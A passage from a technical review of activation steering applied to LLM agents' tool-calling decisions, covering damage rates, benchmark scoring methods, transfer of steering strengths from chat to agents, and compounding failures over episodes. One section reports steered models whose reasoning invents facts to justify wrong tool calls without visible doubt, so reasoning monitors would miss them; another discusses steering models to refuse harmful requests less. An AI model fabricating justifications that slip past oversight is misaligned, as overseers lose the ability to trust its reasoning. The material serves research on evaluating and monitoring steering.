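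Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5 had the largest gains, and both are successes by the usual measure. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering corrected 92 mistakes and broke 13 correct decisions, a net gain of 79. The best of ten random directions gained 50. In Phi-3.5, steering corrected 107 mistakes and broke 52 correct decisions, a net gain of 55.

### Two damage rates

Whether 52 broken decisions is a lot depends on the denominator. Li and Li define two rates:

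overall damage = broken decisions / all decisions that were correct before steering

damage when touched = broken decisions / correct decisions on which the detector fired

In Phi-3.5, the detector fired on 93 of the 264 correct decisions, and steering broke 52 of those 93. Overall damage is therefore 19.7% (52/264), and damage when touched is 55.9% (52/93).

The overall damage rate is lower than damage when touched because it includes 171 correct decisions that the detector left alone, so steering could not break them. If the test had contained another 2,000 such decisions, overall damage would be 52/2,264, or 2.3%, which is within the 5% limit that Li and Li later adopted, but damage when touched would still be 55.9%.

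The overall rate estimates how often users would be affected if real requests resembled the test. The rate when touched measures how reliable the intervention is when active, which matters more if real requests set off the detector more often than the test requests did.

The Phi-3.5 detector also fired on 200 mistakes, and steering corrected 107 of them, or 53.5%. Steering therefore fixed mistakes and broke correct decisions at almost the same rate. The net gain of 55 came from the detector firing on about twice as many mistakes as correct decisions. At these rates, steering would break more decisions than it fixed if fewer than about 51% of the steered decisions were mistakes. With a more accurate model, which makes fewer mistakes, the share could easily fall below that.

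Making the detector more cautious didn't solve the problem. Even when Li and Li required a confidence of 0.9, steering broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to. Across five runs with different random seeds, some also with different settings, the net gain ranged from 53 to 67, and steering broke between 16 and 52 correct decisions. The well-documented run did the most damage of the five, but even 16 broken decisions would put overall damage at 6.1%.

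The surviving records for Qwen2.5-7B contain only totals, but these set a lower limit on the damage. Steering acted on 202 decisions and corrected 92, so at most 110 were correct beforehand. It made 13 correct decisions wrong, which is at least 12% of the correct decisions it acted on. The records don't show how many wrong decisions it changed into different wrong ones.

Li and Li do have that information for four models:

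| | Phi-3.5 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes moved to the right action | 107 | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Mistakes moved to another wrong action | 46 | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Correct decisions touched | 93 | 6 | 50 | 11 |
| Correct decisions broken | 52 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Between 27% and 42% of the mistakes that changed became different mistakes. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they can affect a user. For example, the model might ask an unnecessary question instead of running an unnecessary search.

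Qwen3-8B has the cleanest results, and it is the only model for which Li and Li accept the claim that steering repaired the decisions. Steering damaged none of its 211 correct decisions, which puts the 95% upper limit on the overall damage rate at 1.4%. But the detector touched only six of those decisions, so the upper limit on the damage rate among touched decisions is 39%. Ruling out a rate above 5% among touched decisions takes at least 59 of them with none broken, by the same calculation as for broken calls. None of the three later models had that many, and Li and Li acknowledge that Qwen3-8B would have failed a test based on this rate.

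### What scoring by likelihood leaves out

In the SAKIKO audit, Li and Li tested models on When2Call by computing the average log-probability per token that each model gave to four candidate replies. They counted the reply with the highest average as the model's decision, so the models never wrote replies of their own. This method is quick and repeatable, and it isolates the choice of action from everything else.

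The benchmark also supplied the tool calls, so the model didn't have to write them. A steered model could give the highest score to a well-formed call but, when writing its own reply, produce a malformed call or something that fits none of the four replies. The benchmark didn't run the calls either, so a correct decision shows only that the model scored the right kind of reply highest. The 52 broken decisions in Phi-3.5 are good evidence that steering changed how the model scored replies, but weaker evidence about how often a working agent would act wrongly.

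Li and Li prepared a second four-action benchmark, ACEBench, where models would write free-form replies. It failed their checks before any steering, partly because no single kind of mistake occurred often enough.

### Fewer tool calls and fewer details recovered

Chen and colleagues, who used heading-specific steering to cut tool use on maths problems, also tested it on requests that leave out details the agent needs. In this test, the agent uses the steered tool to ask the user questions, so suppressing the tool makes the agent less likely to ask for clarification.

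The study reports two scores for how many missing details the agent recovered. This table gives the first, with the average number of tool calls per request in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered away from asking | Steered towards asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.8 (3.80) | 14.3 (2.34) | 13.9 (4.82) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 (3.77) | 16.3 (1.32) | 15.5 (4.20) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 31.4 (1.80) | 27.4 (1.64) | 24.9 (3.05) |
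| Mistral-Small | 45.7 (2.52) | 31.1 (1.81) | 28.9 (3.62) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.7 (2.71) | 33.2 (2.47) | 31.4 (3.59) |

Steering away from asking questions lowered the recovery of details in all five models. Chen and colleagues conclude that many of the suppressed questions were necessary. That is probably part of the explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its calls along with most of its recovered details.

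The last column doesn't fit that explanation. There, removing the vector's direction from the activations, instead of adding the vector, led every model to make more calls than before. Recovery still fell, slightly further than when the calls were suppressed. The extra calls may have been web searches, which the prompt also allowed, or questions about the wrong things. Steering may also have disturbed the model more generally, and steering with a random vector of the same length could have tested that on this task. The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of whether it asks the right ones.

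Malformed output can also lower the final score. When Chen and colleagues built and applied a vector with actions written in JSON, accuracy on maths problems fell from 33% to 1%, largely for this reason.

### Correcting a habit of calling too often

Unsteered models often call a tool when they should ask or decline. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, looked for the source of this habit in six models on When2Call. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active when the model called a tool, and others that were more active when it asked for information. They then defined a margin m, the average activation of the first group minus the average of the second, and fitted the probability of a call:

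P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β and β₀ are fitted parameters. A model with no built-in bias for or against calling would have β₀ = 0 and a 50% chance of making a call when the features are balanced (m = 0). β₀ was positive in all six models, so at balance each was more likely than not to make a call.

The fit also gives the steering strength, because shifting the margin by −β₀/β cancels the preference. At every token, Shi and colleagues add a vector that should produce this shift. They don't use a detector to decide when to steer, so steering affects every decision and the two damage rates are equal.

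The models wrote replies, and another language model sorted each reply into one of the four actions. The figures below are percentages of correct decisions, averaged over six versions of the vector that differ in their number of features.

| Model | Call needed, unsteered | Call needed, steered | No call needed, unsteered | No call needed, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 | 91.8 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
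| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 | 91.7 | 37.6 | 54.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 91.7 | 86.7 | 34.7 | 45.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92.0 | 89.9 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 98.6 | 89.8 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2 | 99.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

In Qwen3.5-9B, the share of needed calls that the model got wrong rose from 3.6% to 8.3%, which would matter for an agent that must make ten calls to finish a task. The abstract describes the loss in call accuracy as negligible, and a loss of four or five points looks small next to gains of up to 17. The Gemma models did worse. The 1B model lost more than it gained, and the 4B model hardly changed. Shi and colleagues treat both as reference cases because their features barely separate needed calls from unneeded ones.

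Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. In Qwen3.5-4B, steering cost 4.16 points where a call was needed and gained 13.31 where none was. If a share w of requests needs a call, the overall change is

13.31 · (1 − w) − 4.16 · w

which is zero at w = 0.76. The benchmark's overall scores imply that about 55% of its requests needed a call, so steering improved the total. In an agent that needs a call on 90% of its turns, the same steering would lower overall accuracy by about 2.4 points.

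The change in each group's accuracy is also a net figure, equal to corrections minus new mistakes. Where a call was needed, Qwen3.5-4B was already right 96% of the time, so there were few mistakes to correct, and steering must have changed between 4.2% and 8.2% of all such decisions from right to wrong. Where no call was needed, the possible range is much wider. The 13-point gain could come from 13 corrections and no new mistakes per 100 requests, or from 33 corrections and 20 new mistakes.

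The scoring method also seems to make a large difference. Li and Li recorded 45% accuracy on When2Call for the unsteered Qwen3.5-9B, which they dropped before steering because it was one correct refusal short of their minimum. Shi and colleagues recorded 70% for the same model. The two studies may have counted correct decisions differently, so likelihood scoring may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that damage measured by likelihood will be the same size in written replies.

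### Comparing the measures of harm

The three studies measure the damage from steering in quite different ways.

| | SAKIKO | Heading-specific steering | Over-calling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the study identifies the action | Likelihood of four ready-made replies | The heading the model writes, in full runs with tools | Another model sorts the written replies |
| Measure of harm | Correct decisions that steering broke | Fall in the average task score | Fall in accuracy where a call was needed |
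| What can stay hidden | Malformed calls and failures when a call runs | Which decisions changed | Corrections and new mistakes that cancel out |

The "minimal impact" of the over-calling correction on valid calls can't be compared directly with Phi-3.5's 55.9%, because the first is a net loss over all requests that needed a call and the second is the share of decisions selected by a detector that were broken.

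An engineer can combine the better parts of these designs by running the model on each request with and without steering, then having a person or a well-tested judge label both replies with one of the four actions. A separate before-and-after table for each correct action shows how often steering fixed a mistake, introduced one or replaced one with another. The test should also include requests that call for a direct answer, since When2Call has none. If outputs are sampled, the engineer should run the unsteered model twice to see how many decisions change by chance.

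Studies often report how many decisions steering flipped, which measures control rather than harm. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built a vector from coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss". In telecom conversations from τ²-Bench, a test of agents, adding the vector to Qwen3-8B's activations turned 70% of text replies into tool calls, as judged by the first token. This measure counts a flip as a success even when it replaces a good reply with an unnecessary call.

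### When the reasoning defends the wrong call

Many models reason in text before they act, so a person or a monitoring program might be able to spot a bad decision in that text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested what the reasoning looks like when steering changes the decision. They steered Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B towards or away from tool calls on When2Call and on BFCL, a standard function-calling benchmark, with 100 requests for each direction.

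One request was "play baby Shark", and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool was for volume and that the user might want the song, then concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". The call names a real tool and gives it a valid value, so it would pass every check on its form.

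Reasoning didn't protect Qwen3-4B from steering. At the highest strength on When2Call, steering towards calls flipped 62% of its decisions when it reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could also predict from its activations whether it would call a tool, so the choice was evidently well under way by then. Given one case that ended in a call and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time.

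Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered reasoning with the original and put the change into one of six categories. The judges agreed on the category for 161 decisions that flipped from no call to a call, across both steered models and both benchmarks. In 108 cases, the reasoning invented facts, argument values or user wishes. In another 48, it mentioned an obstacle, such as a missing detail or an unsuitable tool, and then dismissed it on weak grounds. It visibly wavered in only four.

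By contrast, of the 88 flips away from a call on which the judges agreed, 61 showed much more hedging or an argument that changed direction, while 23 moved to the new action fluently, with no sign of conflict. In one of the hesitant cases, the user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The unsteered model searched immediately, but the steered model expressed uncertainty about whether it also needed the state, then asked for more information.

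A monitor that checks the reasoning for doubt would therefore miss nearly all the flips towards a call. Reasoning length isn't a reliable sign of a flip either. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B away from calls on When2Call, the reasoning became 1.4 times as long where the decision flipped and 2.3 times as long where it didn't.

The highest strengths tested were 12 and 30 times the average difference between the two groups of examples, so gentler steering may leave different traces. The judges didn't assess whether the decisions were right, and some flips may have corrected a mistake. The judges saw the steered and unsteered reasoning side by side and knew which was which. A monitor watching a deployed agent sees only the steered reasoning, so it would probably find the problems harder to spot.

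Reading the reasoning can still help if the reader checks its claims instead of judging how sensible it sounds. In the volume example, nothing in the user's message mentions volume or the number 100. A monitor would have caught the bad call if it had traced each argument back to the request or an earlier tool result, and checked separately that the tool could do what the user asked. When the model switches away from making a call but its text stays fluent, the switch is harder to catch because there are no arguments to trace. The monitor then has to determine independently whether the request needed a tool.

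## Moving a chat-tuned setting into an agent that acts over many steps

Engineers usually choose a steering strength on single chat replies, which are easy to generate and grade. The same strength can have a larger or smaller effect in an agent, because the model is reading a different kind of prompt. The agent also takes many steps, so a small failure rate per call can ruin a large share of episodes. Even a strength that has the same effect in the agent as in chat can break one call in twenty, so engineers have to measure both the steering effect and the failure rate per call.

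### What is different about an agent's context

A chat test may give the model only a question. An agent's prompt also includes instructions, tool schemas and, as the episode goes on, tool outputs. Adding the steering vector at every token changes how the model processes all of this text, most of which has no equivalent in the chat test.

An agent also takes its own earlier output as input, whereas each prompt in a chat test starts with a new context. If steering makes the agent search for trains on the wrong day, the results stay in the context for every later step, and turning the vector off doesn't remove them.

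An agent's prompt can change a model's behaviour even without steering. Pinto found that unsteered Qwen2.5-7B refused 72% of a set of harmful requests in chat, but only 61% of the same requests as an agent. Steering for refusal therefore starts from a different baseline in each setting.

### Measuring the same vector in both settings

Pinto's study is the most direct evidence on whether a steering strength chosen in chat carries over to an agent. Pinto released it in July 2026 and has since replaced it with a revised version that reaches a different conclusion. The revised version covers eight cases in six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Four of the models are steered in one direction, to refuse either more or less often, and the other two are steered in each direction in turn.

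Each case gives the model the same 200 requests in chat and as an agent. The agent version wraps the request in a ReAct scaffold, a common format in which the model writes a thought, then an action, then reads the result. The tools are dummies that return fixed values. Pinto runs both versions at a series of steering strengths, with matched random directions as controls. The model always outputs the most likely token. There are 137,600 runs in total.

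In each setting, Pinto fits an S-shaped curve to the responses measured at different steering strengths. The curve's four parameters are its floor, ceiling, steepness and midpoint. The midpoint is the half-effect strength, the α at which steering produces half of its maximum effect. Pinto calls it the EC50, a term from pharmacology. If an agent needs less steering than a chat model to reach the same point, its half-effect strength is lower.

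Llama-3.1-8B needed slightly more steering as an agent. Its half-effect strength for inducing refusal rose from 4.84 in chat to 5.85. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6, so the agent needed only 62% of the chat strength. Gemma-3-12B's also fell to 62%, although in that model's units the drop was 886. The other cases that passed Pinto's checks moved down or hardly moved:

| Model and aim | Change in half-effect strength | 95% interval |
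|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | +1.0 | +0.8 to +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | −0.2 | −1.3 to +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | −10.9 | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | −5.5 | −7.9 to −3.2 |

Llama is the only model here that needed more steering as an agent than in chat, and its result is fragile. When Pinto excludes the steering strengths at which the vector separates the two settings no better than random vectors do, Llama's change stays positive but its interval includes zero. The evidence that agents can need much less steering is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can need more.

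The same α has a different relative strength if the norm of the residual stream differs in the agent's prompt, but Pinto measured the norms at the start of the episode and found that they don't account for the changes. Converting α to η would therefore not have been enough to carry a setting across. A longer prompt also gives the vector more tokens to act on, but most of the change remained when Pinto steered matching parts of the two runs.

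The first version of the study suggests that the difference comes from the agent prompt's thought-and-action format. In Qwen2.5-7B, Pinto turned the chat prompt into the agent prompt step by step, adding a line describing the agent's role, then the thought-and-action format, then the tool schemas, and finally a real loop with tool results. The format alone produced essentially all of the change in the vector's effect. Steering only up to the first tool result reproduced 88% of it, while steering only afterwards reproduced none.

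This is plausible for refusal, since a model tends to decide whether to refuse before it does anything else. It also means the study measures what happens when the prompt changes, and provides little evidence about damage that builds up over a long episode.

### Why one comparison isn't enough

The first version of Pinto's paper divided the effect of steering each model as an agent by the effect in chat. The ratio was 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B, 1.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B. Pinto concluded that steering has a stronger effect on some models when they act as agents and a weaker effect on others, but withdrew that classification in the revised version because the ratio depends on the steering strength used.

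Suppose the response in each setting follows the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − m)/4)), with a midpoint m of 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent. The midpoints come from Qwen2.5-7B, but the curve's shape, which is the same in both settings, is invented.

| Strength α | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 12 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
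| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

How well the vector appears to transfer from the chat model to the agent depends on which α is used for the comparison. The agent appears twelve times as sensitive at α = 20, but the vector appears to transfer unchanged at α = 50. An engineer who chose α = 30 because it made the chat model refuse about a third of requests would get an agent that refuses nine in ten.

In Pinto's data the curves also differ somewhat in shape, so the ratio can be above or below 1. It crossed 1 at some strength in every case where Pinto could compute it, so the same model would count as an amplifier at one strength and an attenuator at another. Two cases could also have nearly the same ratio even though their half-effect strengths had moved in opposite directions.

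Shifting the curve along the strength axis fitted the data better than stretching it vertically in all five cases where Pinto compared the two, though the advantage was clear in only three after Pinto removed strengths too high to be informative. The half-effect strength is therefore a better summary than the ratio, but an engineer should still compare the two whole curves, because curves with the same midpoint can differ at other strengths.

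For now, the only reliable way to find an agent's half-effect strength is to run the sweep in the agent. Predicting the shift from the model's activations before generating anything would save a lot of computation, and Pinto's forecast came very close on the four models available at the time. But when Pinto committed to a prediction for a new model family before running its sweep, the prediction failed both of its tests.

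### A collapse that looked like a shift

One of the two excluded cases is the collapse mentioned earlier, in which Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B to refuse more. The agent's response was 0.995 at a strength of 30 and −0.005 at 43. If these values reflected the agent's behaviour, steering would have made it refuse almost everything at 30 but had no effect at 43.

In fact, at 43 none of the 200 chat runs and only two of the agent runs produced coherent text, and Pinto counts a refusal only if the output is coherent. The analysis dropped the chat point because it had no coherent output to score, but kept the agent point. Two runs were too few to compute an uncertainty, so the software used the smallest value it allowed, which gave the least reliable point on the curve the most weight.

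The resulting fit grouped OLMo with Llama as a model that needs more steering as an agent. Including OLMo would have doubled the number of such cases. A rule that drops a steering strength from both curves when either has too few coherent runs at that strength would have excluded this point from the fit.

Pinto also reports that adherence to the scaffold's format collapses as steering strength rises, and that the screen for excessive strengths doesn't detect this collapse. The strongest settings in the agent's sweep are therefore the least trustworthy, even where a judge would pass the text.

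### How far Pinto's results reach

Pinto, the study's only author, chose the questions, decided what to claim and reviewed the results, while an autonomous AI system designed and ran most of the experiments. The models tested are small by current standards, and no independent group has repeated the measurements. The paper documents its own errors at unusual length, which helps readers judge it.

The chat prompt also includes an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacks, so part of the shift could come from removing that sentence rather than from the agent scaffold. The scaffold adds only 144 tokens in most of the models and 158 in the other, far fewer than the instructions and schemas of a typical working agent. At some strengths, few pairs of runs were coherent in both settings, so parts of the curves are poorly determined.

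The dummy tools are a larger limitation for anyone planning a long task, because they return the same values whatever the agent does, so a bad call has no consequences. The number of turns is uncertain too. At the half-effect strength, Pinto can confirm that at least 73% of Llama's agent runs went through five turns, but in one of the included cases the confirmed share is only 4%. The study doesn't measure whether an agent completes a task, and Pinto leaves tests on outside benchmarks to future work.

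### How failures add up over an episode

Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls, and each is valid with probability q, independently of the others. All 20 are valid with probability q²⁰. If the harness returns an error and the model gets one more attempt, a call fails only when both attempts do. With independent attempts, the probability that every call eventually succeeds is

(1 − (1 − q)²)²⁰

| Valid calls | All 20 valid, no retry | All 20 valid, one independent retry |
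|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |

Suppose a steering vector lowers validity from 99% to 95% on a test of single calls. Without retries, the share of 20-call episodes with no broken calls would fall from 82% to 36%. To keep that share at 95%, the agent can break only about one call in 390. A test of 300 calls with no failures can establish a failure rate of at most 1%, which still allows a broken call in 18% of episodes.

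The last column, in which retries fix almost every failure, assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. With steering, that is doubtful for several reasons. The vector that disturbed the first attempt is still on during the second. If the software always picks the most likely token, the second attempt can differ only because the context now includes the failed call and the error message. Language models readily repeat patterns from their context, so the model may copy the failed call. Some requests are also harder than others, so a call that failed once is more likely than average to fail again, even if nothing carries over from the first attempt.

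Let c be the chance that a retry fails after a first failure. With 95% validity, each call then fails for good with probability 0.05c:

| Chance that the retry also fails | Episodes in which all 20 calls succeed |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 95% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 36% |

An engineer can estimate c by collecting failed calls from the steered agent and letting it retry each one. They can also retry some with the broken call removed from the context and some with the vector switched off, then compare the results. If removing the call helps, the harness can remove it before every retry. If only switching off the vector helps, the steering strength is too high for writing calls.

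Failures can also depend on one another. If they cluster in a few difficult tasks, more episodes finish without an invalid call than q²⁰ predicts. In an extreme case, an agent that breaks every call in 5% of episodes and none in the rest has 95% validity and finishes 95% of episodes. If validity instead declines as steered text fills the context, fewer episodes finish than first-call validity would suggest. An agent that starts at 99% validity and loses half a percentage point with each call is at 89.5% by the twentieth. It makes all 20 calls correctly in only 30% of episodes, compared with the 82% predicted from the first call alone. The log should therefore record each call's position in the episode.

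Steered activations can persist along with the text. Most software saves computation by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at every step. If an engineer turns the vector off halfway through an episode, the stored results still carry its effects. Pinto avoided this issue by recomputing the full context at every turn. A planned comparison with stored results ran to 14,800 episodes but was inconclusive, because one set ended with 199 requests and the other with 200, and the preset rules required them to match.

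Limiting the disturbance at each token doesn't necessarily limit it over an episode. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers agents in three of their middle-to-late layers, chooses the strength afresh as the model writes. It takes the largest value from a fixed list that satisfies

KL(P ‖ P_α) ≤ ε

where P and P_α are the next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Divergences of this kind add up along a text. Over T tokens, the total can be as large as Tε. With an illustrative ε of 0.01 and an episode of 2,000 generated tokens, the limit is 20, which would allow the steered model to make a typical unsteered episode about 500 million times less likely. The cap may well prevent a sudden breakdown at one token, but it can't certify the episode.

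### Steering an agent after a tool returns a wrong answer

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measurements of how steering affects an agent's final answers. The researchers wanted to make agents more suspicious of tools that return wrong results. In one test, the agent runs Python code to solve an arithmetic problem, and the researchers alter the number the code returns. They multiply or divide it by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reverse its sign in half of the problems. The agent has adopted the error if its final answer uses the altered number.

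A probe on the activations after the first tool result distinguished genuine results from altered ones with nearly perfect accuracy, even when the agent accepted both. That made steering look promising. Yang and colleagues computed the average difference between activations after altered results and after genuine ones, using 200 problems. They then added this vector during other problems so that the model would treat the result more like an altered one.

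They steered three adjacent layers at every token from the first tool result onward. A strength of 1 adds the typical gap between altered and genuine results at each layer. The test used 100 new problems. Each allowed up to four rounds of tool calls, followed by a request for a final answer, with at most 300 tokens per turn.

The first two columns of results below give accuracy when the tool works and when it returns an altered number. The last two also cover runs with altered numbers. A failure is a run without a complete final answer that could be graded. All figures are percentages of the 100 problems.

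| Model | Strength | Accuracy, genuine results | Accuracy, altered results | Errors adopted | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100 | 23 | 58 | 0 |
| | 0.25 | 100 | 29 | 45 | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 99 | 18 | 40 | 0 |
| | 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 | 17 | 28 | 0 |
| | 0.25 | 99 | 7 | 25 | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 95 | 7 | 29 | 0 |
| | 1 | 24 | 10 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100 | 28 | 46 | 23 |
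| | 0.25 | 99 | 29 | 42 | 27 |
| | 0.5 | 96 | 28 | 39 | 31 |
| | 1 | 87 | 27 | 31 | 41 |

At a strength of 1, steering has the intended effect on Qwen3-30B, reducing adoption from 58% to 3%. But it also reduces the agent's accuracy when the tool returns genuine results, from 99% at a strength of 0.5 to about 10% at 1. A sweep that ended at 0.5 would have missed this drop.

In the table, Qwen at strength 0.25 adopted 13 fewer errors but gave only six more right answers, because the other seven were wrong in some other way. At full strength, 57 of its 100 answers were wrong but didn't match the altered number. In GPT-OSS-20B, adoption fell by 15 points between 0 and 1 while failures rose by 18, so the agent mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. Only Qwen at 0.25 improved accuracy by more than one problem, and its gain of six could well be chance.

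Some of the failures may be coherent text. A model that treats a result as suspect may check it again, and with 300 tokens per turn and four rounds, it could run out of tokens or rounds. Yang and colleagues don't divide the failures into broken calls, truncated reasoning and nonsense, which would each need a different remedy. They also start steering after the first tool result, so the first call is always unsteered. In GPT-OSS-20B, 23 of the 100 runs received no tool result and therefore no steering, which dilutes the measured effect of steering in every figure for that model.

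Reversing the vector unexpectedly helped Gemma-4-31B. At −0.5, it got 36 of the 100 altered problems right, compared with 17 without steering, though it adopted about as many errors as before. In Qwen, the same reversal raised adoption to 83% and cut accuracy to 2%. Gemma's improvement is one more reason to include negative strengths in a sweep, but Yang and colleagues didn't test them with genuine results, so it is unknown whether the reversal hurts Gemma's performance there.

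### Scoring whole episodes

The arithmetic test has a single right answer and no lasting consequences. Benchmarks for agents run every call and check what the agent has done. According to *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), the 200 basic multi-turn tasks in the function-calling benchmark BFCL cover file systems, vehicle controls, share trading and travel booking. An agent passes if its calls leave the environment in the right state, even if it took an unexpected route.

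τ-bench adds a second language model that plays a customer. As *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) explains, the agent succeeds only if the database at the end exactly matches the correct one. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix 500 real software problems, and *Klear-AgentForge* allowed up to 200 steps for each. An episode of that length gives small failures far more opportunity to accumulate than four rounds of arithmetic.

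A non-exhaustive search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that varied steering strength and measured task success on any of these three benchmarks. It therefore gave no published example of the most important number for an engineer, which is how many more episodes fail at a given strength.

The closest studies don't directly test moving a chat-tuned setting into an agent that acts over many steps. Gong and colleagues used the newer τ²-Bench but counted only how often a reply began with a call. They retuned their vector's strength for other subject areas, using examples from each, which fits Pinto's finding that a strength is specific to the context it was chosen in. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) evaluates an adaptation vector on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and on τ-bench, but the method resets the vector whenever the user sends a new message,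 so the results don't describe a fixed vector that stays on for the whole episode.

An engineer can fill the gap for one agent by running the same tasks at several steering strengths, including zero. The results should separate episodes that end in the right state, end in the wrong state, and hit the step limit, because an agent that gets stuck is a different problem from one that books the wrong train. They should also include step counts, because an agent that recovers from every broken call may keep its success rate while taking twice as many steps, and would then fail under a lower step limit.

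These comparisons are noisy because once the steered agent does anything different, the simulated customer may reply differently, and the two episodes no longer match turn by turn. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* reports that the simulated customer adds significant variance, and *Klear-AgentForge* averages four runs for the same reason. An engineer needs nearly 400 independent episodes at each steering strength to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 50% to 40%. Running 200 tasks twice is less informative than running 400 different ones, since a task that is too hard for the agent will usually fail both times.

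Replaying recorded episodes takes less compute than full runs and can supplement them. The engineer takes contexts from unsteered runs, adds the vector for the next call only, and checks whether the call is still right. This gives a precise estimate of the damage per call, because the steered and unsteered calls have the same context. It leaves out the effect of steered mistakes on later calls, so comparing the success rate it predicts with the rate in full steered runs shows how much those mistakes add to the damage.

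## Reducing the damage

An engineer who sees too many broken tool calls can lower the steering strength, but this also weakens the intended effect. Other remedies are meant to preserve the effect with less damage by changing when the vector acts, how far it moves a token's activation, how it alters the residual stream, or how the model responds to it. The engineer can also leave the steering unchanged and restrict what the model can write. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on chat replies and benchmarks, but few on tool calls.

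### Steering only when a detector fires

Gated steering applies the vector only to inputs or tokens that a detector selects. The gate reduces how often steering is applied, but not the damage it does where it is applied. In the SAKIKO audit, for example, steering broke a far smaller share of all correct decisions than of the correct decisions it acted on.

The gate that Wang and colleagues built for tool calls, the Activation Steering Adapter, works in six steps:

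1. The model reads the prompt, and the adapter takes the activation h at the last token in a middle layer (layer 18 in Qwen2.5-1.5B).
2. A router, which is a small linear classifier, assigns the request to code, maths, search or translation.
3. A probe trained for that domain estimates the probability p that the request needs a tool.
4. The adapter adds the domain's steering vector to a general tool-use vector multiplied by a weight β. Both vectors have length 1. Call the sum u.
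5. If p is above a threshold τ, the adapter replaces h with h + αu. If p is below 1 − τ, it uses h − αu. In between, it changes nothing.
6. The model writes its reply with no further edits.

The router is used because the domain vectors differ considerably, with cosine similarities from 0.03 (search and translation) to 0.42 (code and translation). A single vector would push a search request partly in directions that belong to other domains.

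The published rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B imply a test of 96 requests that needed a tool and 96 that didn't, so they can be turned back into counts:

| | Unsteered | Full adapter | No gate | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls where a tool was needed | 11 | 34 | 35 | 10 |
| Calls where none was needed | 14 | 5 | 48 | 8 |
| Calls that named a wrong tool | 1 | 10 | 23 | 1 |

Removing the gate raised unnecessary calls from 5 to 48 and added only one needed call. Needed calls that passed every check on format, tool and arguments rose from 10 without steering to 27 with the full adapter.

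The adapter's main drawback was more wrong tool names, which appeared in 10 of 39 steered calls, compared with 1 of 25 unsteered calls. Routing errors explain only part of this increase, since 7 of 35 calls still named a wrong tool when the researchers supplied the true domain. The extra calls made under steering may also come from requests for which the model would have chosen a wrong tool anyway.

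The damage to syntax is harder to establish. One of the paper's tables gives a format validity of 0.949 for the full adapter, which is 37 of 39 calls. Another gives 0.88 for the same setting, which doesn't match any whole number of calls out of 39. The parser also accepts Python notation when the JSON is invalid, so the share of valid calls might be lower than either figure in a harness that accepts only JSON.

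Even with the adapter, the model missed 62 of the 96 needed calls. The detector was probably not at fault, because a probe at that layer almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't. A probe this accurate might allow a simpler design, in which the harness writes the marker that opens a call whenever the probe fires. Wang and colleagues didn't test this baseline, which would show how much the steering adds to the detector and whether the wrong tool names come from the vector or from the requests.

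The adapter's effect also depends on what the model can already do. In the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5, steering produced no calls. In a larger model that the paper calls Qwen2.5-8B (the public series has a 7B model but no 8B), the researchers chose a new layer and strength, and steering then raised the F1 score from 0.38 to 0.64.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

A detector can also decide token by token whether to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures how far each token's activation h already lies along the steering direction, using the projection ρ = h · v̂, where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. A classifier trained on good and bad replies sets a boundary m for ρ. Two methods leave tokens at or above m unchanged but differ in what they do with the rest.

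Steer-to-target-projection (StTP) moves every token below the boundary to the same target s:

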